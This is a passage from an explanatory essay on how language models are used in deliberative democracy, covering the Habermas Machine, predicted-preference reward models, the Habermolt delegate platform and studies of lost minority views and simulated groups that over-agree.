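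Goyal and colleagues applied this measure to two online deliberative polls, in 2022 and 2023, each with a control group that only answered the surveys. Deliberation reshuffled opinions more than answering the survey twice did on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. They take this as a sign that people reconsidered the issues instead of drifting towards the average. But it is weaker evidence against conformity than it looks, because participants talked in rooms of about 5 to 12. If each room had converged on its own average, people from different rooms would also have changed places in the overall ranking.

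For a third event, with 617 participants in 116 groups, the team used a language model to classify 6,232 statements from the discussions. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, as did their members who had not spoken about it, though to a lesser extent. The link was stronger where speakers justified their positions, while new information made no comparable difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that a group loses something when a juror doesn't share a good reason.

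### Facilitators and chairs

Facilitators can add opinions as well as draw them out. In the recorded discussions from Scotland, they took a position 15% of the time and introduced a new idea 31% of the time. They usually took the notes too, so the same person could suggest an idea and then write down what the group had said about it. These figures come from one assembly and may not be typical. Morán, Stasiak and colleagues point out in *Global facilitation revisited* that researchers have paid little attention to facilitators, especially outside Western countries.

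The Scottish facilitators asked members for reasons only 12% of the time. Members said what should or should not happen in 83% of their contributions, but gave a clearly linked reason for only 6% of these demands. During the first five weekends, they ignored more than 22% of one another's counter-arguments. The researchers partly blamed the organisers for emphasising "common ground" from the start, which they thought had discouraged criticism. One organiser replied that strangers had managed to talk respectfully about emotive and complex issues, even if they engaged less rigorously with the evidence. Members did take counter-arguments more seriously once they began drafting and voting, but by then they had already formed many of their proposals.

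In Ireland, people other than the members may write the first draft. *Reflections from the Chair* explains that the chair and a secretariat of civil servants draft proposed recommendations from summaries of the sessions. Members then discuss, refine and vote on these. A member's remark may pass through someone's notes and a summary before it reaches a draft, and it can lose a condition or a reason at each step. Members can object to the draft, but they may not notice these omissions.

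### Tracing ideas through a student assembly

A student assembly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) provides an unusually detailed record of lost ideas. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara organised it to study how suggestions turn into recommendations, and describe it in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (2025). Nineteen undergraduates spent three days discussing how to make the campus more sustainable. Everyone wore a microphone, which produced more than 40 hours of audio. The students drafted 29 recommendations, and 16 reached the required 80% support.

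The researchers asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to pick out every explicit suggestion in the transcripts, and it found 488. They then used a second model to turn each suggestion and recommendation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. They used these lists to find the 100 suggestions furthest from any recommendation, and read those themselves.

Fifty-four of those 100 proposed a specific action. Existing recommendations already covered 33 of these, and several of the other 21 repeated one another. That left 13 separate ideas that the researchers thought the students could have turned into recommendations. One was to use washable tableware in the dining halls all year, and another was to limit portion sizes to reduce waste.

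The 13 ideas came from 11 different students, so the group had not systematically ignored one person. Forgetfulness does not fully explain the losses either, since four of the ideas came up on the last day. Two came from one drafting session and were about food, on which the students wrote three other recommendations. The students may have been tired or reluctant to add more. The researchers could not establish why any particular idea disappeared.

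Thirteen is a rough figure. The researchers, not the students, decided which ideas were workable, and they did not examine the other 388 suggestions. Some of those may have resembled a recommendation but included a condition that the final wording dropped. The researchers also told the model to skip remarks that were ambiguous or cut off. This removed many false matches, but it would also leave fewer suggestions to trace from delegates who were often interrupted.

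The team also used o3-mini to collect the passages in which each student revealed a view on a given recommendation, which helped explain why votes changed. On the second day, the students supported a text calling on MIT to divest its endowment from fossil fuels, but the text failed after they added a five-year deadline. One student had favoured gradual divestment from the start, provided it did not take money from climate research or poorer students. The student voted for the first version but turned neutral after an expert explained that fossil fuel investments made up a tiny part of the endowment and that selling them would be difficult and have little effect on the companies.

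Six others withdrew their support. Three said they had changed their minds, and three said the assembly's central question had affected how they voted. An official who saw only the result might conclude that the students opposed divestment, and would not learn that at least one of them still valued it in principle but no longer thought it a priority.

### Why a high vote can hide minority reasons

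The vote on a successful text can be just as misleading. In the invented town-centre jury, 17 of the 20 jurors supported closing the high street on Saturdays for a one-year trial. Suppose 15 of them want cleaner air, one hopes the shops will attract more visitors, and one uses a wheelchair and wants more room to move. If the text mentions only air quality, all 17 can still honestly vote for it, giving it 85% support even though it omits two jurors' reasons.

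Because of the omission, the council may end the trial if the air readings hardly change, even if the trial has made the street usable for people in wheelchairs. The juror in the wheelchair had little power to prevent the omission, because the text needed 16 votes and would have passed without that juror's. Under a unanimity rule, the same juror could have insisted on an extra sentence.

A high vote also gives no information about ideas that dropped out earlier. Even if all 19 MIT students had voted for all 16 adopted recommendations, the other 13 ideas would still have been missing.

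Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest giving officials an account of the participants' values and reasons alongside the recommendations. They also suggest using their method during an assembly to remind delegates of ideas they have left out. A jury could do a simpler check without software. Before the final vote, each juror would mark the sentence that gives their main reason, and anyone who could not find one could ask the group to add it.

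## How a language model drafts a group statement from written opinions

Juries often miss opinions in conversation because someone stays silent, gives way when interrupted or makes a point that the note-taker doesn't record. Collecting opinions in writing avoids some of these problems. If every participant types a paragraph in private and a language model drafts a statement from all the paragraphs at once, a shy participant can supply as much material as a talkative one. The draft may still favour some people over others, depending on how developers trained the model, what they asked it to write and how they choose among its drafts.

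### An early system, from 2022

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built one of the early systems of this kind at DeepMind, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They started with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They wrote 152 questions by hand, used Chinchilla to generate 3,500 more, and removed any that were nonsensical, needed technical knowledge or might provoke discriminatory remarks. That left 2,922 questions, such as whether to tax sugary drinks or renationalise the railways. The study cost about £46,000 and involved 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups of four or five.

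Participants had five minutes to write an opinion without looking anything up. The model then drafted some statements, and participants rated each one on two seven-point scales, one for how much they agreed with it and one for how well written it was.

Developers had trained Chinchilla to continue text, not to follow instructions. Bakker and colleagues therefore worded their prompt, the text they fed into the model, as the beginning of a document about a citizens' jury. It gave the question and each person's opinion, then stopped where the jury's consensus "after a good debate" should appear. They chose this format because they thought jury reports were a good template for consensus statements. The group had not debated, but the prompt was worded as if they had debated and agreed. The most likely continuation was therefore a statement of agreement, whether or not the opinions supported it.

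### Supervised fine-tuning

Many of the prompted drafts were good enough to use as training material for the next step, supervised fine-tuning. Here developers pair each input with a target text and adjust the model's numbers to make that target more probable. For an input x and a target made of the fragments y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each fragment of the target, given everything before it. If training raises the probability of one fragment from 0.25 to 0.5, that fragment's share of the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69. After thousands of examples, the model is more likely to produce similar texts for new questions too.

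Each training input was a question with a group's opinions, and each target was a model-written statement that participants had given an average quality rating above 5 out of 7. The first round of training used 1,525 targets, and the second added 2,355. The team shuffled the opinions on every pass so that their order would matter less.

Bakker and colleagues chose the fine-tuning targets by quality and ignored the agreement ratings, so that the drafts would keep a range of stances. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to write statements well, but not to satisfy a particular group. The quality scale was not neutral either. Its instructions told participants that a good statement is clear and coherent and justifies its position, which probably favours a text that takes a side over one that sets out a disagreement. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have given higher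 quality ratings to statements they agreed with.

To suit a particular group, the system produced 16 drafts, used a second model to predict how far each participant would agree with each one, and picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. The drafts differed because the system shuffled the opinions before writing each one and chose each fragment of text partly at random. At every step, it drew from only the most probable fragments, enough to make up 80% of the total probability.

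About half the time, at least one person in a group took the opposite side from the others on the original question. The table compares four versions of the system on these divided questions. A statement counts as unanimous if everyone at least "somewhat" agreed with it.

| Version | Drafts less divisive than the question itself | Questions with a unanimous statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 drafts | 65.6% | 40.8% |
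| Fine-tuned, one draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted, with three examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted, without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Fine-tuning alone did not increase unanimity. The gain came from choosing among 16 drafts, and even that is uncertain because the margins of error for the two unanimity rates, 40.8% and 33.8%, overlap. The full system's lead was clearer on agreement ratings, where it beat the prompted versions more than 70% of the time. Participants also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, but those opinions were easy to beat because the people who wrote them were not trying to find agreement.

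The researchers also checked whether the drafts reflected the particular group. They secretly left one or two people's opinions out of some drafts, although the instructions had said that the statements would combine everyone's. The people left out agreed with the result 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale, but rated the writing about the same. So the opinions did shape the drafts, but the difference was small, and people often gave similar ratings to statements that left their opinions out. A participant's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that their own opinion influenced the text.

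Bakker and colleagues picked one example at random from the divided questions with three opinions, and it shows how a reasonable-sounding draft can go wrong. The question was whether to lower speed limits. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted lower, better-enforced limits in built-up areas. Another wanted lower limits in general, to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths. The third was mostly content and liked the reduced limits around schools. The model's statement called current limits appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution. It did not recommend lowering any limit, although two of the three participants had asked for some limit to be lowered. It also used the second participant's reasons to support an education campaign that nobody had proposed.

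### The Habermas Machine, stage by stage

Participants in the 2022 study could rate a statement like this one but not ask for changes. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) let participants do so. They named their system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The generator, which writes the drafts, is again a fine-tuned Chinchilla. Its training data came from 578 groups discussing 1,630 questions. The data included critiques as well as opinions so that one model could write both first drafts and revisions.

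A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65.
2. The generator produces 16 candidate statements from the question and the opinions.
3. A smaller model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks a winner. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 to make a shortlist, normally of four statements.
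4. Participants rate and rank the shortlist, and the same voting rule picks the group's winner.
5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The generator takes in the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the program makes a shortlist of revised statements in the same way.
7. Participants rank the revised statements and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

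Each round has 64 drafts, 16 for each of the four places on a shortlist. The program discards 60 of them based on predicted rankings before anyone has seen them, and participants read only the remaining four.

A vote also cannot select a view that appears in none of the drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no specific method for producing varied drafts, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. All 16 drafts for the Bloomfield jury, which split seven, three and two, might have recommended closing the road in slightly different words, and any voting rule would then have chosen closure. Tessler, Evans and colleagues would prefer the drafts to mirror the spread of opinion, which for Bloomfield would mean about nine leaning towards closure, four towards leaving the road alone and three towards stabilising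 it.

A caucus mediator meets with each party in private, in what is called a caucus, and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Tessler and colleagues call the Habermas Machine a caucus mediator because participants send it their opinions and critiques in private and see only the resulting statements. Participants don't have to contradict a confident speaker or worry about how their views will sound to the others.

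Because the process is private, participants cannot ask one another what they meant or challenge a weak reason, and they have little chance to build trust. A human mediator in a caucus can ask follow-up questions, whereas the Habermas Machine has only a short paragraph to work from. The procedure includes no expert evidence or fact-checking, so a mistake that several participants share can easily end up in the group's statement.

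### A question about compulsory voting

An online explainer, *habermas machine*, follows one session from the study's supplementary material, in which five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The researchers changed the usual shortlist for this session so that each of the four statements came from a different version of the system, with or without fine-tuning and with or without the predicted vote.

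The full system's statement won the first round. It said that compulsory voting might have benefits but mainly opposed it, and suggested that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, an idea none of the five participants had mentioned. The participants then wrote critiques, and the four revised statements differed only slightly from the first winner. Of these, the group preferred the one from the fine-tuned model without the predicted vote. By the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote.

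The remaining participant had dropped out by the critique stage, and the explainer counts them as still disagreeing at the end. The revision was therefore probably made without the one critique that would have called for a major change, so the session is a poor test of how the system handles a serious objection.

As in the speed-limit example, the model added a policy that nobody had suggested. A good human mediator might do the same, and a new idea can help a divided group. But presenting the idea as the participants' own proposal would be misleading, even though they had a chance to criticise it. A jury could ask the system to mark any proposal that does not appear in the opinions, and then decide separately whether to adopt it.

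### Prompting a general model, and what the instruction settles

Organisers can also skip the training and the predicted votes, and instead paste the question and the opinions into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a summary or a consensus statement. This costs little, and they can change the instruction in seconds. The prompted versions did badly in 2022, but that result is a poor guide to current chatbots, which developers have trained to follow instructions.

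Tessler and colleagues also compared their system with a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer Google model, and found that their own did better. According to *habermas machine*, the test compared how well the two predicted people's rankings of statements. In one version, the researchers ranked the statements by the probability Gemini assigned to each text, as a stand-in for how well Gemini would write. The test therefore cannot show whether participants would have preferred statements written by Gemini.

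If organisers rely on a single prompt, their instruction carries most of the weight in deciding what counts as a fair draft. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that even the Habermas Machine could use a prompt that asks for areas of disagreement instead of a consensus. The choice makes a large difference, as another of Bakker and colleagues' questions illustrates. Four people gave opinions on whether to ban smoking in the home:

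- The first opposed a ban because nobody could police it, but thought it especially important not to smoke near children.
- The second opposed it because the government has no business in people's homes, and also doubted that anyone could enforce it.
- The third supported it because smoking puts pressure on the health service.
- The fourth opposed it because the home is private, but would ban smoking around children.

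The drafts below are invented, but each is a faithful response to its instruction.

| Instruction | Draft |
|---|---|
| Write something all four could accept | Smoking is harmful, and it is worth encouraging people to give it up. |
| Respect the majority | The government should not ban smoking in the home. |
| Set out the disagreement | Three of us oppose a ban, for different reasons. One supports it for the sake of public health. |

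The first draft doesn't answer the question, the second leaves out the person who wanted a ban, and the third recommends nothing. Better writing would not remove these differences, because they come from how the instruction was worded. Whoever words it chooses between kinds of fairness before the model processes any opinions.

The instruction to "respect the majority" is also imprecise, because a majority can agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons for it. Three of the four oppose a ban, but only two mention enforcement, two mention privacy and two mention children. A model given this instruction must either leave out the reasons or overstate how widely some of them are shared.

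Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), studies "augmented democracy", in which software agents help citizens take part in many more decisions than they could handle alone. It defines a majority rule for its study of consensus statements written by language models, which uses opinions from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. For the smoking question, such a rule would favour the second draft. Anyone can check the result against a count, which is much harder with an instruction to find common ground. But a majority rule doesn't require the statement to include a lone dissenter's view unless that requirement is added.

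Elsewhere in the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero builds agents from the records of individual Swiss lawmakers, has each party's agents deliberate, and tests whether the resulting statements cover more of the party's internal range of views than its official communications do. A statement could do well on this test and still misreport what most members want.

The agents may also save citizens some effort. In an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between random pairs of policies from a set of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Models fine-tuned on these choices predicted other choices better than the assumption that people always back the policies of the candidate on their own side. This suggests that an agent can capture views that cut across party lines, but predicting a choice between two policies is easier than writing down why someone holds a view.

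Participants may not realise how much organisers have settled in advance. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's response to the Habermas Machine study. They argue that people may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design choices, such as the ranking method and the tuning. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they may not have known what it was designed to achieve. People might rate a statement differently if they first read the instruction behind it.

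### What newer models have changed

Chinchilla, a model from 2022, could take in only a handful of opinions at a time. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the largest context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once) grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Opinions in the Habermas Machine study averaged 65 words, so a thousand of them would total 65,000 words, which Gemini 1.5 could already handle in 2024. The old limit was part of the reason for using groups of five, and organisers of a jury of 20 no longer have to split it up to fit the context window.

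Organisers can also do without a specially trained model for drafting statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that one could build a Habermas Machine from prompted chatbots, with one prompt to write the drafts and another to predict rankings. This would keep the separate voting step, so organisers could inspect and change how the system weighs people's preferences instead of leaving that to the chatbot's summary. A human facilitator could also use the system for first drafts and edit them before the participants see them. That would restore some human judgement, but it would also let the facilitator slant the text again.

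*Habermolt* (2026) also automates the participants' side. Each user has a personal AI agent that writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and can draft statements of its own. Users can edit everything their agent produces at any time, including the memory it uses in other deliberations, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine cannot change an opinion or critique within a round after submitting it. Habermolt has no fixed rounds or separate critique stage, so users who disagree with something edit it directly.

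Habermolt suits people who cannot all be online for the same hour, and users who correct their agent's memory once can improve how it represents them in later discussions. But misrepresentation can also enter at an earlier stage than in the Habermas Machine, which starts from words that participants wrote themselves. In Habermolt the opinion may already be a model's guess, and a user who ignores the platform's weekly review emails may never correct it.

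### Merging statements from many tables

Even if a model can process a thousand opinions at once, people cannot easily check the result. Nobody is likely to compare a one-page statement with 65,000 words of opinions and notice anything missing or made up. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also warn that a system built to satisfy a very large group might produce short, bland statements with little substance.

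One proposal is to divide a thousand residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would produce a statement for each table, merge the tables' statements in ten clusters of ten, and then merge the ten cluster statements into one. The process would take 111 merges, but a person checking a single table would have to read only ten opinions, or about 650 words. Participants could also inspect the statements at each level to find where a point disappeared. Researchers used a similar method in 2021 to summarise whole books with a model that could process only about 1,500 words at a time, but the method still needs testing for deliberation.

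Each merge can also lose detail. A table might summarise its requests about fares, later buses and a hospital route as "improve bus services", which might become "better transport" in its cluster's statement and "better public services" in the final text. Each step would look like a fair summary of the one before, but the council would no longer know what people had asked for.

Seating also affects which views survive. Suppose 100 of the thousand residents share a view that the others reject. If they sit together at ten tables, they will write ten of the 100 table statements. If chance puts one of them at each table and the table statements leave out lone dissenters, their view will be lost in the first merge.

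Repeated majorities can reverse the result. If 1,000 people sit at 100 tables of ten, the tables can be grouped into ten clusters of ten. When each table's statement follows six of its members, each cluster's statement follows six of its tables and the final text follows six of the clusters, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people can determine the outcome even if the other 784 disagree. A jury that votes by table can have the same problem in a less extreme form. Merging by consensus would make it less likely, but a statement beginning "we believe" doesn't show whether six people or all ten support it.

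Organisers could reduce these losses by having each table pass on its statement with a count of how many members held each position and a sentence or two from anyone who disagreed. The view with one supporter at every table would then be recorded in the final merge as having 100 supporters. The organisers would still have to decide who may criticise the later drafts, because a cluster's statement draws on ten other statements that no resident wrote.

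## Predicting which statement each participant would accept

The Habermas Machine generates 64 drafts in each round, too many for participants to read and rate. Its statements averaged 126 words in one experiment by Tessler and colleagues, so comparing all 64 would mean reading about 8,000 words. At roughly a minute per statement, the time Bakker and colleagues allowed for rating, a single round would take more than an hour, over four times as long as the whole procedure takes now. The system therefore estimates how each person would vote on every draft, which means 320 estimates per round for a group of five.

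The idea of predicting people's preferences is older than drafting by language models. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) relates it to "virtual democracy", in which software learns people's preferences and then votes on their behalf, for example on how to distribute donated food. Those systems chose among fixed options, whereas a drafting system has to predict reactions to newly written statements.

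In a later essay, Tessler and colleagues report that they tested the Habermas Machine with parts removed. They found that the predicted vote contributed more than any other part to producing statements that groups endorsed.

### The personalised reward model

The Habermas Machine makes its predictions with a personalised reward model, which is a language model whose final layer outputs a single score instead of the next fragment of text. The model takes the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement as input. A higher score means that the participant is more likely to prefer that statement. The program runs the model separately for each participant and then combines the results. The model has 1.4 billion parameters, a fiftieth as many as the model that writes the drafts.

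The developers train the model on comparisons because nobody can tell them that a statement deserves a score of exactly 1.2. A participant who ranks four statements supplies six pairs, each with a preferred statement and a rejected one. Bakker and colleagues instead had each person rate six statements on a seven-point scale, which gives 15 pairs, and removed pairs with tied ratings. Someone who rated the statements 6, 6, 5, 4, 4 and 2 would supply 13 pairs.

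If the model gives the preferred statement a score of r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the predicted probability of the person's actual choice, and the loss that training reduces, are

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) and L = −log p

One person in the smoking example opposed a ban in the home because nobody could police it. Suppose this person prefers "The government should not ban smoking in the home" to the vaguer "Smoking is harmful, and it is worth encouraging people to give it up". The table shows the loss for some invented scores.

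| Score of preferred statement | Score of rejected statement | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 2.4 | 0.4 | 88% | 0.13 |

Training moves the scores towards those in the bottom row. But the participant who wanted a ban probably ranked the two statements in the opposite order, and no fixed pair of scores can fit both rankings. The model can reduce its loss on both people only by making the scores depend on what each person wrote, which makes it personalised.

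The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged. The training pairs also never compare one person's liking with another's. A high score therefore can't show that one participant cares more than another. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem by converting each person's scores into a ranking. Bakker and colleagues averaged the scores across people, which assumes that the scores are comparable. They say they made this assumption for simplicity.

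Everyone rated each statement twice, and the team dropped participants from the training data if their two sets of ratings differed too much, because it thought they probably weren't paying attention. That left 1,028 of 1,524 people. Some of those dropped may have been careless, but others may have had no firm view or found the statements hard to follow. These people would still have a vote on a real jury, but the model wasn't trained on their ratings.

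### Asking a general model instead

A personalised reward model needs ratings from many people before its predictions are useful. An organiser could instead give a general-purpose model a person's opinion and ask how that person would judge a statement. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than chance at this but worse than the Habermas Machine's reward model. The machine's developers attribute the difference to their model's training on human preferences for this task.

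Fish and colleagues had more success by giving a model more information about each participant. They asked 100 US residents several open questions about abortion. Each person then rated how well five statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a person's written answers and four of the five ratings with their explanations, then asked it to predict the fifth rating.

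They recorded the average of GPT-4o's possible ratings, weighted by probability, rather than its most likely rating. If it put a probability of 20% on a rating of 3, 50% on 4 and 30% on 5, they recorded 4.1. Averages produce fewer ties, which matters when a program has to decide which of two people a statement suits better.

Repeating this for every person and statement gave 500 predictions, which missed the true rating by 0.93 points on average. When the same person had given two statements different ratings, the predictions put them in the right order 87.4% of the time. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the figure was 83.3%, so the model was not just identifying popular statements. Most errors involved ratings only one step apart.

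These figures probably overstate how well the method would predict in practice. The five statements took distinct positions, whereas a drafting system may have to choose among 16 versions of nearly the same compromise. One opinion on abortion also often predicts another, which may be less true of opinions on a subject such as a local bus timetable. A jury that collected only a paragraph from each member would not have four earlier ratings and explanations to base predictions on. Fish and colleagues prove that their method represents a population proportionally, but the proof assumes perfect predictions.

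### Using the likelihood of a statement

It is also possible to predict a person's reaction without asking the model for a rating. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, told a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to paraphrase a participant's opinion. They then supplied a candidate statement as if it were the paraphrase and measured how probable the model found it. For a statement made of M fragments, the score is

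s = (1/M) Σ log p(aₖ | the opinion and the fragments before aₖ)

If a two-fragment text has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its score is −1.04. A second text with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 would score −1.96, so the model would predict that the person prefers the first. Dividing by M prevents long statements from scoring lower merely because they are long.

Blair and Larson tested the score on 42 people from the abortion survey, each of whom had rated five statements. They correlated each person's five scores with the five ratings, using the full opinion and then only its last 75%, 50% or 25%. The more of the opinion the model had, the better the scores matched the ratings. The same people appeared in every condition, so the improvement can't be due to people with long opinions being easier to predict for other reasons. Blair and Larson describe the correlation as "somewhat low" even with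 the full opinion.

One likely reason is that likelihood reflects familiar wording as well as agreement. A statement full of stock phrases is probable after almost any opinion, and an unusual proposal may get a low probability even if the participant would strongly agree with it. But the score also responds to substance. In one check, Blair and Larson measured how telling the model that the user favoured stricter gun control affected the probabilities in a sentence. When they changed "less strict" background checks to "more strict" ones, this effect changed most at the altered word, and much less in an unrelated remark about a favourite colour.

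The choice of predictor can change which statement looks best. Blair and Larson tried a method that looks several fragments ahead while writing to find text with a high likelihood for every participant. Measured by likelihood, its statements suited the least satisfied participant much better than those of a prompted version of the Habermas Machine. But when GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on each participant's behalf, the look-ahead method did slightly worse.

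That reversal is not very surprising, because the look-ahead method was searching for a high likelihood. The same thing can happen when a program picks the best of 16 drafts by predicted votes. The winner may be the draft that people would like most, or the one whose appeal the model overestimates most, and a large overestimate is more likely with more drafts. Having participants vote on a shortlist offers some protection, but it doesn't help if the model rated a good draft too low to make the shortlist.

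### How unequal accuracy becomes unequal influence

Errors in prediction are more troubling if they fall mainly on certain people. Suppose the model correctly predicts one participant's choice between two drafts 90% of the time. If that person prefers draft A, the predicted vote goes to A 90% of the time, and if they prefer B, it goes to A 10% of the time. Their real preference therefore shifts the chance of a vote for A by 80 percentage points. At 60% accuracy, it shifts the chance by only 20 points. At 50%, their preference has no effect, even though the program still counts a vote in their name.

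Prediction errors can reverse the result in a group of five, for example when three people prefer draft A, two prefer draft B, and the errors are independent.

| Accuracy for the three who prefer A | Accuracy for the two who prefer B | Chance that A wins the predicted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 60% | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 60% | 89% |
| 60% | 90% | 30% |

In the last row, the draft that most people want loses 70% of the time, even though every predicted vote counts equally. If the model were equally poor at predicting everyone, that draft would win slightly more often than not. High average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a predicted vote is fair.

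Blair and Larson's result suggests that people who find it hard to explain themselves in writing might lose influence. The Habermas Machine's word limits allow one person to give the model twenty times as much material as another. An opinion that has been cut short differs from one written to be short, since a practised writer can make a position clear in a sentence. But people who struggle to explain themselves are probably harder to predict, and private written opinions were supposed to help some of them.

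Tessler and colleagues compare inaccurate predictions to a confusing ballot paper that only some voters can fill in properly. They add that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or who differ from the people in the training data. The Habermas Machine was trained on a sample with too few people over 65, an age group that any representative jury would include.

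One suggested remedy is to let the count reflect the model's uncertainty instead of forcing a single guess. This can make the result less erratic, but it doesn't restore a lost vote. If the model gives someone a 60% chance of preferring A and a 40% chance of preferring B, that person adds 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which nearly cancels out. Another suggestion, asking that person a follow-up question, is more promising because it gives the model new information. Participants could also see the rankings predicted for them and correct any mistakes.

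A jury could use votes it already collects to check whether the predictions are more accurate for some members than for others. If 20 jurors each rank a shortlist of four statements, each ranking gives six pairs to compare with the predictions, for a total of 120. Six pairs are too few to judge the accuracy for one juror, but 120 could reveal a large gap between groups, such as older and younger members.

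### Delegating the whole deliberation

An AI delegate can replace nearly all of what a participant does, whereas predicted votes replace only one part. On *Habermolt*, a platform where personal AI agents write opinions and rank statements for their users, an agent first interviews its user and stores what it learns in a memory file. At intervals the user sets, it checks the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. Users may not know about most of the deliberations their agents join. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

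The developers wanted to know whether agents conveyed their users' particular views or just the model's usual answer. They measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means that the measure detects no difference in meaning between two texts.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Number of opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without involving the user | 766 | 0.745 |
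| On an outside system that the user ran | 107 | 0.747 |
| After interviewing the user about the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memory files did not reduce this similarity. Opinions from agents with longer files were very slightly more like the others, although the developers note that people with long files may be an unusually similar group.

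This suggests that agents fall back on a standard answer when they lack their users' views on the topic. The developers warn that diversity is an imperfect sign of faithful representation, since people may really agree. They also say they cannot tell which part of the process causes the similarity. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the people interviewed probably chose a subject they care about, so their views might have been more distinctive anyway.

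Users can correct their agents, but of the 91 users with an opinion from an agent on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have checked. Correcting the memory file changes what the agent writes in future but not its earlier opinions in other deliberations, so an agent that has taken part in many deliberations can leave mistakes in many of them.

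When somebody adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next checks in. These placeholder positions count in the vote, even though they reflect neither the user's view nor a prediction of it.

The developers also tested whether the winning statements represented the agents behind them. They compared ten methods on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. For each agent, a judge decided whether a method's statement represented that agent better than a simple summary did. The developers counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two texts. Habermolt's method did best with both judges, winning 62% of the comparisons judged by GPT-5.4-mini and 93% of those judged by Claude Haiku 4.5.

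A summary whose prompt asked the model to be specific won 26% of the time when GPT-5.4-mini was the judge and 87% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. Both judges rated it as giving policymakers much more to act on than Habermolt's own statements. The developers conclude that a statement must become somewhat less representative to be specific, but Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments suggest that the loss would be very small. The experiment cannot show which judge is more accurate, because the people the agents represented did not take part.

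### Simulated groups that agree too much

To test whether delegates reach the same result as people, researchers need a human discussion for comparison. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) uses recorded text chats in which small groups tried to solve a logic puzzle. Each group saw four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and had to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. For this rule, the right answer is every vowel and every odd number, but most people get it wrong at first.

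Shao set aside 100 groups for the test and created one agent for each participant. Each agent started with the answer its participant had given before the discussion, and had no access to the discussion itself. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, in both an ordinary chat mode and a reasoning mode. Each group was simulated three times in each mode under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,800 simulated discussions. The table shows, for the main set of instructions, the share of groups that ended in full consensus, meaning that every member gave the same final answer.

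| Comparison | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| The 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51.1% | 85.2% | 95.6% |

The first row exaggerates the difference. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the records keep the last answer each of them selected. One silent person with an outdated answer is enough to rule out consensus, whereas the agents almost always spoke and always had to give a final answer. The second row is a fairer comparison, and it still shows gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points. Shao found almost the same gaps by counting only the answers that people had submitted.

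When Shao let every discussion run to its full length instead of ending it at consensus, consensus was still 87% in chat mode and 100% in reasoning mode, so early stopping was not the only reason the agents agreed. The reasoning agents also reached consensus in 98.7% of groups when the cards had neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", so they did not need to recognise a famous puzzle to agree. However, 74% of all groups in that test agreed on a wrong answer.

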